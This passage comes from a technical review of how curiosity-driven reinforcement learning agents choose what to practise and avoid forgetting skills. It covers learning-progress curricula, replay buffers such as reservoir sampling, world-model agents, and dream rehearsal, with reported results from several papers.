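- Stack: set one cube on top of the other.

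The modules were designed by hand, but the agent decided which to practise. One network handled all of them, with the module and the target as extra inputs. The training loop ran as follows:

1. In 10% of episodes, the agent tests itself on a random module, without the random disturbances it normally adds to its actions. In the others, it picks a module by the formula above, with ε = 0.4.
2. It draws a target at random within the module and attempts it.
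3. After a self-test, it updates its estimates. Competence is the average result of the last 300 tests in a module, and progress is the difference from the 300 before that.
4. It trains on stored experience, dividing each batch among the modules in the same proportions.

The agent always learned Reach first and Push second, while the order of the other two modules varied between runs. In one run, its competence at Pick and Place dropped at around 80,000 episodes, after it had mastered the module. Absolute learning progress on that module rose, and the agent became more likely to choose it. This is the intended behaviour, but the evidence is a single run with no control. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they looked for a disturbance whose timing they could choose.

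In one experiment, agents trained on four modules: Reach, Push, and Pick and Place with one cube, and Push with a second cube. After 237,500 episodes, the second cube's perceived position was shifted by 0.05 units, the largest error at which a push still counts as successful. Average success fell by about a quarter. Agents that chose modules by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random. Each figure comes from ten runs, and the difference was statistically significant.

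Shifting the sensor made the old movements wrong, so the agent had to replace them. This is not quite a test of forgetting, because the network had lost nothing. The experiment shows that the rule directs practice towards a skill that has got worse, whatever the reason. It doesn't separate the effect of practising the skill more from the effect of training more on stored experience, because the same proportions governed both.

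In another experiment, Colas and colleagues added up to seven impossible modules, which involved cubes that moved at random out of reach. The advantage of choosing by learning progress over choosing at random grew with the number of impossible modules. With four learnable modules and seven impossible ones, an agent that chooses at random spends about 64% of its attempts on modules it can't learn.

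A single network learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, while an agent with a separate network for each module needed about 450,000. The single network was probably faster because it could use what it learned from one skill to learn related ones. But Colas and colleagues acknowledged that a shared network is more prone to forgetting. The method worked in quick tests with ten achievable modules, but they expected it to fail with many more.

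Self-testing also gets slower as the number of modules grows. If one episode in ten is a test and there are *N* modules, each module is tested about once every 10*N* episodes, so filling a window of 300 tests takes about 3,000*N* episodes. That is 12,000 episodes for four modules and three million for a thousand. A large loss of skill would start to move the average before the window filled, but small losses could go unnoticed for a long time. Colas and colleagues note that their moving averages react late to changes.

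### Minecraft, with and without attention to losses

Whether the agent counted losses of skill mattered a great deal in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools that give access to further materials. It received the name of one of 107 items and had five minutes to obtain it. The researchers supplied the list, so the agent did not invent its own goals, but in two of the five versions its learning progress determined which item came next.

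These versions used two running averages of each item's success rate, one fast and one slow. Their difference gives learning progress:

$$LP = p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}.$$

One version used the absolute value of learning progress, and the other replaced negative values with zero. Both put about 90% of the practice on the 20% of items with the highest scores. They also gave more weight to changes at low success rates, because the aim was to obtain as many items as possible rather than to perfect a few.

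Most versions also had an exploration bonus for collecting items other than the requested one. The dynamic bonus covered only items that the agent obtained less than 10% of the time when asked. It stopped applying to an item once the agent's success rate on it rose above 10%, and applied again if the rate fell back below that.

| Choice of the next item | Exploration bonus | Items obtained, out of 107 |
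|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 17 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 43 |
| Uniform | Dynamic | About 70 |
| Signed progress | Dynamic | 79, with repeated collapses |
| Absolute progress | Dynamic | 82 |

The final totals for signed and absolute progress are close, but the two agents got there very differently. With signed progress, the number of items repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle with the example of a sapling, which grows on the surface:

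1. The agent gets slightly better at finding saplings, so the rule selects them more often.
2. It therefore spends more time on the surface and gets better at other surface items too, which attracts still more practice there.
3. It spends less time underground and forgets how to obtain underground items when asked.
4. The losses don't count as progress, so nothing sends it back down.

Only 24 of the 107 items were surface items, so the total fell sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the rule measured some positive progress underground, and the agent soon recovered the items. Kanitscheider and colleagues took the speed of the recovery as a sign that much of the skill was still present in the network. The version that used absolute progress increased practice underground as soon as performance there began to fall, and avoided the cycles.

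This is the most direct evidence that counting losses protects skills, because the two versions shared everything else. Even the dynamic bonus, which becomes available again for lost items, did not prevent the collapses under signed progress. But each version ran only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though Kanitscheider and colleagues report that results varied little between runs.

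Their measure is less informative about how well the agent kept each skill. It counted an item as obtained if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time, so an agent's success with an iron shovel could fall from 90% to 10% without changing the total. Similarly, the extra weight on low success rates makes a drop from 95% to 85% count for less than a similar change in a skill the agent has barely learned.

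### Predicting competence at 25,000 goals

Estimating a separate success rate for each goal is impractical when there are thousands of goals. If an agent tested itself once on each of 25,000 goals after every 1,000 training episodes, it would run 25 test episodes for every training episode. It could instead update a goal's estimate only when it practises that goal, but it would then miss the effect of practising other goals. Grouping similar goals helps, but somebody has to choose the groups, and a group's average can hide the fact that the agent has forgotten one of the goals.

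*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict competence. The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. It reads a description of its goal and surroundings and chooses an action. A second copy of the model reads the same description and estimates the probability of success. Each copy has its own small set of trainable weights, while the original weights stay fixed.

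The estimator trains on the goals and outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes, with more weight on recent ones. Its output is $C_\theta(g)$, where θ stands for its trainable weights. The program also saves those weights after each update and keeps the last 100 versions. To calculate absolute progress, it asks the newest and the oldest saved version about the same goal:

$$\widehat{ALP}_t(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\rvert.$$

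Here *N* is the number of updates between the two versions. The agent need not have tried the goal at either time, because both estimates can draw on results from similar goals. If a household robot began to fail at several drawers, such an estimator could predict that the robot would also have trouble with a drawer it had not touched for weeks. The agent then chooses goals in proportion to these values, and the share of random choices falls from 100% at the start to 20%.

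Gaven and colleagues built a text world, Little-Zoo, to test the method. A goal combines an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. The agent can grasp things, grow a plant by bringing water to a seed, grow a young herbivore by feeding it the plant, and grow a young carnivore by feeding it the herbivore. Growing a carnivore takes at least ten correct actions. Many goals are impossible, such as growing a lion when the scene has no water.

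They drew 25,000 goals from almost 20 million combinations. In this sample 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants and 0.7% growing herbivores. Only about 0.1%, a few dozen goals, involved carnivores. Each agent trained for 500,000 episodes, and Gaven and colleagues repeated the training with 8 random seeds for each of four selection methods:

- MAGELLAN, with the learned estimator.
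- Online-ALP, which tracked every goal separately and updated it only after practice.
- EK-Online-ALP, which tracked five groups defined with expert knowledge, including one for all the impossible goals.
- Uniform choice.

Every 5,000 episodes, each method was tested on 64 goals from each of the four categories of possible goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in all four. Online-ALP never mastered the carnivore goals. EK-Online-ALP, which used expert-defined groups, learned faster than MAGELLAN because it could dismiss 20,000 impossible goals as a single group.

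Two further baselines estimated competence by running separate test episodes, which required too much computation for the full experiment. In a shorter comparison, MAGELLAN's estimates were about as accurate as theirs, without any such episodes.

MAGELLAN's estimates also generalised to goals outside the training set. The average gap between predicted and actual success across the four categories was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assigns zero competence to any untried goal. MAGELLAN's gap was 0.30 for carnivores, where it overestimated how well the agent's skill would transfer. When the estimator had to use the language model's original representation of goals and could not reorganise it, the agent got no further than growing plants.

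### What happened when the goals changed

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals during training. They stopped one MAGELLAN run at ten points, 50,000 episodes apart. At each point they swapped in unseen goals from the same categories and continued training for another 50,000 episodes with each of the four methods, using 8 seeds for each.

The outcome depended on what the agent was learning at the time. After 50,000 episodes, it had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no measurable progress, so the estimates could not guide its choice of what to learn next. The expert groups helped it find new learnable goals soonest. After 150,000 episodes, it was still learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and continued with them, matching the expert groups and outperforming the other two methods.

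Late in training, when only a few carnivore goals remained unreliable, success fell after the switch under uniform choice and Online-ALP and did not recover within the 50,000 episodes. It stayed high with MAGELLAN and the expert groups. Gaven and colleagues attribute the decline to the time the agents spent searching among mostly unproductive goals, which destabilised them. Choosing what to practise can therefore harm skills an agent already has, even when the new goals are of a familiar type.

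None of these experiments measures retention separately. The success curves would show the loss of a whole category, but Gaven and colleagues do not calculate a forgetting score or follow individual goals. After each replacement they tested only the new goals, so an agent could have lost the ability to reach some of the old ones without affecting the results. They also don't compare remedies for forgetting. Every agent trained from a store of past experience and kept the original language model fixed, and either could have protected its skills. They didn't test a version with signed progress, so the results don't show how much of MAGELLAN's success came from counting losses of skill as well as gains.

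### Does upkeep crowd out learning?

One objection from 2019 was that an agent with very many skills would have little time left to learn new ones.

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when that would happen. Suppose each skill needs *c* practice episodes in every *T* episodes to stay in shape, and practising one skill does nothing for the others. Then *n* skills take up a fraction *nc*/*T* of the agent's time, and there is none left for learning once

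$$n = \frac{T}{c}.$$

If a skill needs 10 practice episodes in every 10,000, the limit is 1,000 skills. Learning slows down well before that. Let a new skill take *L* episodes to learn. The repertoire then grows as

$$n(t) = \frac{T}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct/(TL)}\right).$$

With *L* = 2,000, the agent takes 1.4 million episodes to reach 500 skills and 4.6 million to reach 900. If it never had to practise old skills, it would take 1.0 million episodes for 500 skills and 1.8 million for 900.

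The selection rule doesn't guarantee a sensible division of time either, because it treats losses and gains alike. Suppose 100 old skills each slip by 0.02 while one new skill improves by 0.3. The losses add up to 2.0, so, as the objection predicts, the new skill gets only 0.3 / 2.3, or 13%, of the practice that the rule allocates.

Measurement noise makes this worse, because the absolute differences it produces average above zero even when a skill is stable. Suppose an agent measures a skill with a constant competence of 0.95 in two windows of 300 attempts each. Chance alone will produce an average absolute difference of about 0.014, which adds up to about 14 across 1,000 such skills. A skill that had really dropped by 0.2 would then receive less than 2% of the directed practice, although that is still about fourteen times what a stable skill would get. Concentrating practice on the highest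 scores, as Kanitscheider and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

Their Minecraft results are the best evidence so far against the objection. The agent with absolute progress practised old items only sporadically, and that was enough to prevent collapses while the repertoire grew to 82 items. Maintaining skills can take few episodes if they fade slowly or if a little practice restores them, as the quick recoveries under signed progress suggest. It can also take fewer episodes when skills overlap. An agent that crafts an iron pickaxe has to gather wood and stone on the way, so it rehearses several easier items. If every practice episode maintains *k* skills, the limit in the calculation rises to *kT*/*c*.

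The agent in MAGELLAN had far more goals, 25,000, but only about 5,000 were possible, and those belonged to four families, each building on the one before. To grow a carnivore, for example, the agent had to grow a plant and a herbivore first. Neither this agent nor the Minecraft agent had to maintain thousands of unrelated skills. The objection is therefore still unanswered for a robot whose thousand skills have little in common, and nobody has measured how the share of practice spent on upkeep changes as the number of such skills grows.

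### Losses that go unnoticed

Learning progress is calculated from measured changes in competence, so it doesn't reflect losses that haven't been measured. Suppose the robot last opened the drawer a month ago, when its estimated competence was 0.9. Training on towels has since reduced its real competence to 0.4. If the robot updates the estimate only after practising with the drawer, the estimate stays at 0.9, measured progress is zero, and the drawer gets no extra practice.

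Random exploration will eventually reveal that a skill has been lost, but this takes longer as the number of goals increases. With 2,000 goals and 20% random choices, each goal comes up at random about once every 10,000 episodes, and one failure isn't enough to tell a lost skill from bad luck. CURIOUS tests modules at random so that it doesn't have to rely on practice, but a module's average can still hide the loss of a particular target.

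MAGELLAN can infer losses of skill from similar goals, but it has little recent data to work from. At its final exploration rate, about 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes in its training store are random choices. With 25,000 goals, each has about a 4% chance of appearing among them. The estimator must therefore extrapolate for most unpractised goals. It should detect a loss that affects a whole family of goals, but it could miss an isolated one.

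The robot can also stop practising a skill it has completely lost. If competence at the drawer falls from 0.9 to 0 within one window, absolute progress reaches 0.9 and the robot practises the drawer heavily. If the practice doesn't succeed in time, both the earlier and the current estimate will soon be 0. Progress is then zero, exactly as for an impossible goal, and the robot practises other goals. Likewise, a skill that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and stays there gets extra practice only while the fall is within the window.

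Favouring goals with low competence does not necessarily solve this. One variant in the survey by Colas and colleagues multiplies learning progress by the failure rate, but the product is still zero when progress is zero. The dynamic bonus in Minecraft is more useful because it depends on the level of competence rather than on its change. If the agent completely loses the ability to obtain an item, that item goes back into the bonus and stays there until the agent can obtain it again.

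Such a bonus applies equally to goals that were never possible. Kanitscheider and colleagues later realised that their list had included six items, besides the 107, that the agent could not obtain. A record of each skill's best past performance would distinguish lost skills from impossible goals, because only a lost skill has a high peak. The robot could then keep returning to any skill well below its peak. But if the owners had removed the drawer, the robot would keep trying to open it forever. Learning progress lets the agent abandon such goals, and for the same reason the agent can also abandon skills it could have relearned.

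### When language models choose the goals

Some recent systems use a large language model to identify interesting goals, on the assumption that it has absorbed human judgement about what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game.

Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After a short practice round, players had 144 attempts, chose a potion each time, and learned immediately whether the recipe had worked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. A player who had found one recipe and repeated it would do very well during the 144 attempts but fail most of the test. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times.

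| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it. Its median test score was 0.17, the score expected of a player who knew one recipe out of six. People explored more widely, and once they had worked out the recipes they tended to cycle through them, although nobody had told them about a test or offered a reward for learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rehearsed in cycles and learned nearly everything. A rule based purely on learning progress would not produce this kind of rehearsal, because a recipe that works every time shows no progress.

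Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's test score only to 0.32. GPT-5.4, which played the original online version through a web browser, scored 0.18. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and Molinaro and colleagues think newer ones might behave differently.

The main experiment provides little evidence about forgetting, because the models' weights did not change and the models could always see their full history of attempts. GPT-5 failed the test because it had never learned most of the recipes. But Molinaro and colleagues also shortened the history, leaving the models only their last 12 to 120 trials. Most did worse during free choice, in the test or in both, yet their choice of goals hardly changed, and they did not compensate for the shorter memory by practising old recipes more often.

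## Replaying past experience in curiosity-driven agents

Practising an old skill takes time that the robot could spend on a new one. Replay maintains the skill while taking up less of that time. The robot stores records of earlier attempts in a replay buffer and keeps training on them, so it can rehearse the drawer task while its arm is folding towels. However, camera images take up a lot of memory, so the robot eventually has to discard some records.

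### Which memories to keep

An agent with a replay buffer repeats a short cycle:

1. It makes an attempt and stores the trajectory, which records what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. If the buffer is full, it discards something to make room.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and trains its networks on it.

The usual buffer is first-in-first-out, so the oldest trajectory goes first. Reservoir sampling gives every trajectory the same chance of surviving, whatever its age. When trajectory number *t* arrives at a buffer with room for *n*, the agent stores it with probability

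$$\min\left(\frac{n}{t},\,1\right),$$

and if the buffer is full, it removes an old trajectory at random.

To see why this treats all ages alike, take trajectory number *s*, which arrived when the buffer was already full. It got in with probability *n*/*s*. Each later trajectory *u* gets in with probability *n*/*u* and then has a one in *n* chance of displacing it, which makes the risk 1/*u*. The probability that trajectory *s* is still there after *t* arrivals is therefore

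$$\frac{n}{s}\cdot\frac{s}{s+1}\cdot\frac{s+1}{s+2}\cdots\frac{t-1}{t}=\frac{n}{t}.$$

Suppose the household robot has room for 1,000 trajectories. It practises the drawer 1,000 times, then cups 1,000 times, then towels 2,000 times.

| Skill | Attempts | Left in a first-in-first-out buffer | Left in a reservoir, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| Put a cup on the shelf | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
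| Fold a towel | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) compared four rules for choosing which experiences an agent stores for replay. Keeping the most surprising experiences, which might seem the natural choice for a curious agent, led to catastrophic forgetting, as did keeping the most rewarding ones. An agent is surprised by what it has not yet learned, so a buffer of surprising experiences contains little about what it can already do. Matching the overall distribution of past experience, as reservoir sampling does, prevented forgetting. Keeping experiences unlike those already in the buffer also prevented it, but worked slightly less well.

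### A farming robot with a small memory

*Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces* (Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which an agent that chose its own practice had a replay memory. The agent was a simulated robot for very small farms, which moves a camera along two axes above plants. It had nine goals, each an image to reproduce by moving the camera to the right place. One small network predicted what the camera would see from a given position, and another computed which position would produce a given image.

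The robot usually chose the goal whose prediction error had changed most since the last attempt, whether up or down. This is a version of absolute learning progress, based on prediction error instead of success. In 15% of cases it chose a goal at random. After every 16 new samples, it trained both networks on those samples and everything in its memory.

Schillaci and colleagues compared memories of 0, 160 and 320 samples, running each setting five times for 5,000 steps. Without a memory, the robot's estimates of where to move for each goal fluctuated as it switched between goals. The average error on 50 test images fell over time when the robot had a memory, and the larger memory gave better results.

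They also varied how fast the memory changed. At each update, the new sample replaced each stored item with probability *p*, so an item survives *k* updates with probability $(1-p)^k$. With *p* = 0.1, fewer than half the items last seven updates, while with *p* = 0.01 about 93% do. In the smaller memory, fast replacement reduced the prediction error sooner, but slow replacement reduced it further in the end.

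This experiment combined a remedy for forgetting with practice the robot chose itself, but it used only nine goals and two motors. It measured average prediction error, which doesn't show whether the robot forgot how to reach any particular goal.

Replay can also help an agent learn more from a new experience. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Mental Replay enable Efficient Online Adaptation*, Tanneberg, Peters and Rueckert (2018) used it on a real robot arm that had to plan its way around unfamiliar obstacles. When the arm's movement differed from the plan, this triggered learning, and the program generated several variants of that experience to train on. The arm adapted within seconds. This kind of replay does not protect old experiences.

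### Continual-Dreamer

Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested replay and an intrinsic reward together on a larger scale. They started from DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and does most of its practice inside it:

1. The world model trains on trajectories from the buffer. It compresses each image into a compact internal state and learns to predict how that state will change after an action.
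2. The policy trains inside the world model, starting from a stored observation and simulating what its actions would lead to.
3. The agent uses the policy in the real task and adds the new trajectories to the buffer.

Old trajectories can keep the agent's model accurate about earlier tasks and provide starting points for simulated practice. The agent does not need to be told when the task changes.

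The intrinsic reward came from Plan2Explore, a method that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Several small networks, five in the original experiments, each predict what will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar{\mu}(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

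where *K* is the number of networks, $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network *k* and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction. If five networks predict that a pull will open the drawer by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres, the variance is 250. If after some practice they predict 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31, it is 0.5. Disagreement eventually fades even for random events, because all the networks settle on the same average. And since the world model can estimate disagreement in advance, the agent can plan to reach places it expects to find informative, whereas many curious agents calculate novelty only after they arrive.

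In the original work, the agent explored without any external reward and learned particular tasks afterwards. Kessler and colleagues instead trained the policy on a mixture,

$$r=\alpha_i r_i+\alpha_e r_e,$$

where $r_i$ is the disagreement, $r_e$ is the external reward for the task and both weights were 0.9. They also chose the tasks, the order and the time spent on each. Curiosity could change how the agent explored a task, but had no influence on which task it practised.

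### Results with and without curiosity

The first experiment used three tasks from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The tasks were unlocking a door with a key, finding a way past walls, and crossing a field of lava, and each lasted 750,000 steps. The comparison agents were Impala, which has no protection against forgetting, and CLEAR, which adds a replay buffer to Impala and trains the policy to imitate its own past behaviour. Kessler and colleagues ran every agent 20 times and report averages and standard deviations.

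| Agent | Final performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impala | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| CLEAR | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.03 |
| CLEAR, ten times the experience | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | not reported |
| DreamerV2 | 0.72 ± 0.24 | −0.11 ± 0.30 | 0.49 ± 0.83 |
| DreamerV2 with Plan2Explore | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.43 ± 0.22 |

Impala has a perfect forgetting score because it never learned anything. DreamerV2 improved on earlier tasks on average, although it lost some of its ability to unlock the door. Plan2Explore helped the agent solve the tasks sooner but lowered its final score. The experiment was a mild test of memory because the buffer held two million steps and the run lasted 2.25 million, so even a first-in-first-out buffer had to discard very little.

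Minihack, whose tasks come from the dungeon game NetHack, was harder. Some tasks require the agent to push boulders into a river to make a crossing. The agent trained on four tasks for one million steps each, but its buffer held only one million steps, so a first-in-first-out buffer contained only the last task by the end. DreamerV2 now forgot its early tasks, with or without Plan2Explore. Reservoir sampling reduced the forgetting in both cases, and Kessler and colleagues named the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer. Neither Impala nor CLEAR learned the hardest task.

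Other ways of using the buffer did less well. Replaying the trajectories with the most disagreement lowered performance almost to Impala's level, which fits the earlier result about storing surprises. Kessler and colleagues also tried a version without reservoir sampling that penalised changes to the weights from their values on the previous task. It performed poorly even though it received a signal when tasks changed, probably because the penalty kept the weights from changing enough to learn the last two tasks.

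An experiment on a sequence of eight MiniHack tasks compared versions of DreamerV2 that differed only in whether they used Plan2Explore, with five runs each. Adding average forgetting to final performance gives average performance just after training on each task, so the published figures also show how much each version initially learned.

| Intrinsic reward | Just after training | Final performance | Forgetting |
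|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Plan2Explore | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The two versions learned about equally well, but the curious one retained far more of what it learned. Two further changes to the curious version raised its final performance to 0.38, with forgetting of 0.22. These results show that a fading intrinsic reward need not make forgetting worse when the agent also has replay and an external reward. On Minigrid, however, the curious version had a lower final score and forgot more, so the benefit seems to depend on the tasks. Curiosity may help more where rewards are hard to find.

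The curiosity-driven agent also needed a larger replay buffer. When Kessler and colleagues cut the Minigrid buffer to 10,000 or 100,000 steps, the agent with Plan2Explore learned nothing, while plain DreamerV2 did somewhat better. However, enlarging the buffer on the eight Minihack tasks reduced forgetting but slowed new learning, and the agent no longer solved the harder tasks.

Replay can even interfere with learning when the same situation calls for different behaviour at different times. In one test, researchers moved the goal to another place in an otherwise identical grid world. Nearly every run solved either the old version or the new one, but not both. This should be less of a problem for an autotelic agent, since its policy receives the goal as an input and can respond differently in the two cases.

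### When one task fills the buffer

Reservoir sampling preserves the proportions of past experience, including lopsided ones. Kessler and colleagues demonstrated this with 400,000 steps on a simple room task, followed by 2.4 million steps on a river crossing. The buffer held 400,000 steps. Counted by steps, the room task's expected share at the end is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+2.4}\approx 14\%,$$

or about 57,000 steps. Over 20 runs, the agent lost the room task much as it did with a first-in-first-out buffer. Keeping the most varied trajectories didn't save it either.

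An agent that chooses its own practice would probably produce such imbalances constantly. This is an inference from how learning progress works. The agent practises a skill while its competence is changing and then largely leaves it alone, so easy skills take up little of its history and hard ones take up a lot.

Suppose the household robot has ten goals and makes 20% of its choices at random, so each goal gets 2% of the attempts regardless of progress. The robot masters the drawer in 2,000 attempts and returns to it by chance about 2,000 times over the next 98,000. Towels are difficult and take up 60,000 of the 100,000 attempts. A reservoir with room for 10,000 attempts would hold about 400 with the drawer and 6,000 with towels, a ratio of fifteen to one, compared with six to one in the room and river experiment. About half of the drawer attempts would come from when the robot was still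 learning and often failed.

Mastering a task can further skew the replay buffer toward newer experience. Kessler and colleagues noticed that agents finish a task quickly once they have mastered it, so their later trajectories are short. Long, clumsy attempts at the next task then displace many of these short trajectories.

Using absolute learning progress would correct some of this, because the robot would practice a declining skill again and collect new data on it. The robot could also reserve equal space for each goal, since an autotelic agent can label each attempt with the goal it was pursuing. The space per goal would shrink as goals were added, from 1,000 places each with ten goals to five each with 2,000.

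The closest measurement of a learner unbalancing its own data comes from language models. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that practise logic, mathematics and programming problems while an automatic checker marks their answers. The program picks problems uniformly from a fixed set, but under the training method used, the model learns from a problem only if some of its answers are right and others wrong. The problems it learns from therefore depend on its current ability and change as it improves.

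To isolate this effect, they recorded successful answers from such a run and trained two fresh copies of the model to imitate them, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting, measured as the drop from each problem's peak success rate, in all six combinations of model and subject. In one programming experiment, the average drop was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

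Shen and colleagues then added replay of past successes to the reinforcement learning itself. They expected the buffer to contain too many problems that the model already solved reliably, so they favoured problems with low recent success rates. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. In the largest model they tested, it cut the average loss in mathematics from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34% to 41%. These models had no intrinsic reward, and people supplied the problems. A robot that also chose its own tasks could unbalance its data in more ways.

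### Separate stores for recent and older experience

A single replay buffer has to support both learning new skills and keeping old ones. In *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024) split the buffer into two halves, each holding about 262,000 observations. One half kept the latest experience and the other was a reservoir. They cut trajectories into pieces of 512 steps so that a few long episodes couldn't fill the reservoir, and they trained on equal amounts of data from both halves.

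This agent was compared with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, using the same total memory for both. On a sequence of four Atari games, median forgetting over five runs was 0.071 with the split buffer and 0.665 without it, where 1 is the performance of an agent trained on a single game. But the split buffer slowed new learning, with forward transfer of −0.39 compared with 1.05 for DreamerV3. On variants of the platform game CoinRun, neither agent forgot much.

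By the end of the Atari sequence, only 12.5% of the training data came from the first game, yet the agent retained much of its ability to play it. In the earlier experiment, a 14% share was not enough to prevent forgetting of the room task, with a similar number of stored observations (around 65,000). A small share therefore doesn't always lead to forgetting. The experiments used different games and world models, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

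*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to six Atari games and six versions of CoinRun. Median forgetting on Atari was 0.115, compared with 2.263 for DreamerV3. Forgetting can exceed 1 because DreamerV3 played some games far better than the single-game reference before losing the skill. A third agent, which had no world model, scored 0.192, but it had little to forget because it had barely learned to play.

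Changing the split moved the agent along the trade-off between stability and plasticity:

| Share of memory in the reservoir | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.341 | −0.087 |
| 50% | 0.115 | −0.190 |
| 75% | 0.019 | −0.470 |

These figures are for one order of the games, and the differences were less consistent in other settings.

Alyahya and colleagues also split each task's single long session into two shorter ones, which is closer to how a self-directed agent might return to a skill. Just before an Atari game's second session, the median loss on that game was 0.081 with the split buffer and 1.121 with DreamerV3.

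Neither version of the split buffer used Plan2Explore, and both relied on external rewards. The researchers also rescaled the rewards of each Atari game in advance, using results from agents trained on that game alone. Without this rescaling, the agent tended to learn only the games with large rewards. A robot couldn't rescale rewards this way for a goal it had just invented, because it would have no earlier training results to use.

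### The world model remembers, but the policy forgets

All of these agents use replay mainly to keep the world model accurate, on the assumption that the policy will then keep its skills. Nijjer (2026) tested that assumption in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, where the actor is the network that computes the policy. In three separate runs, a DreamerV3 agent learned four Minigrid tasks in sequence, with an unlimited buffer so that it never lost any data.

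In every run, the agent forgot the same task, which involved finding a way past a wall. Success on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, while the other three tasks stayed near 0.8 or above. But the world model had forgotten almost nothing about that task. Its ability to distinguish successful steps from unrewarded ones was 99% to 106% of what it had been when training on the task ended, and it still predicted accurately when an attempt would end.

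Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor, using simulated attempts at the lost task. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs. One run reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, another fell to zero, and the third never rose above 0.57. When the actor instead learned to imitate the best of its own simulated attempts, it recovered the skill in all three runs, reaching between 0.85 and 0.92 without any new steps in the real task.

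Dream rehearsal applies the same idea throughout training. After every 2,000 real steps, the agent makes 50 updates for each earlier task, as follows:

1. It takes stored states from that task and simulates 15 steps from each with its current policy.
2. It scores the simulated attempts using the rewards and values that its networks predict.
3. It trains the actor to imitate the top quarter.

The agent then kept all four tasks in all three runs, and average success on the vulnerable task rose from 0.37 to 0.82. Imitating successful real attempts from the buffer also worked, but raised it only to 0.68. In a longer sequence, dream rehearsal preserved all eight tasks in all three runs.

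An early version of the scoring kept counting predicted value after a simulated attempt had ended. In a task with lava, the agent walked into the lava in between 10% and 38% of the attempts this version selected for imitation. The final version ranks attempts that earn a reward in the simulation above those that only look promising.

Curiosity based on disagreement would probably fail to detect that the actor has lost a skill. Nijjer didn't measure disagreement, but if the world model still predicts an old task well, Plan2Explore's networks are likely to agree about it. This would be an example of the separate forgetting that Baldassarre described.

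Dream rehearsal also takes more computation as skills accumulate. With four tasks, it added about 15%. At the same rate per skill, a robot with 1,000 earlier skills would need 50,000 updates for every 2,000 steps. Nijjer's agents sorted their memories by the training phases in the experimenter's schedule, but the robot would have to sort its memories by goal. Nijjer's agents also had no curiosity bonus, and the eight-task sequence left out tasks that they couldn't begin to learn without better exploration.

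## Freezing skills and storing them in libraries

Replay and renewed practice preserve a skill by training it again. An alternative is to freeze the weights that produce the skill, so that later updates can't overwrite it. The household robot could learn to open the drawer with one small network, store that network unchanged, and start a new one for towels.

Storing frozen skills creates other problems for the robot. Its library grows with every skill, and it has to work out which skill to use. A frozen skill also doesn't adapt when the robot's shoulder motor weakens or its owners replace the drawers.

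### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, made keeping old skills a condition for adding new ones. In this scheme, a program invents its own tasks and modifies itself to solve them. Let $s_{i-1}$ be the current version of the program and $T_1,\dots,T_{i-1}$ the tasks it has solved so far. PowerPlay repeats a loop:

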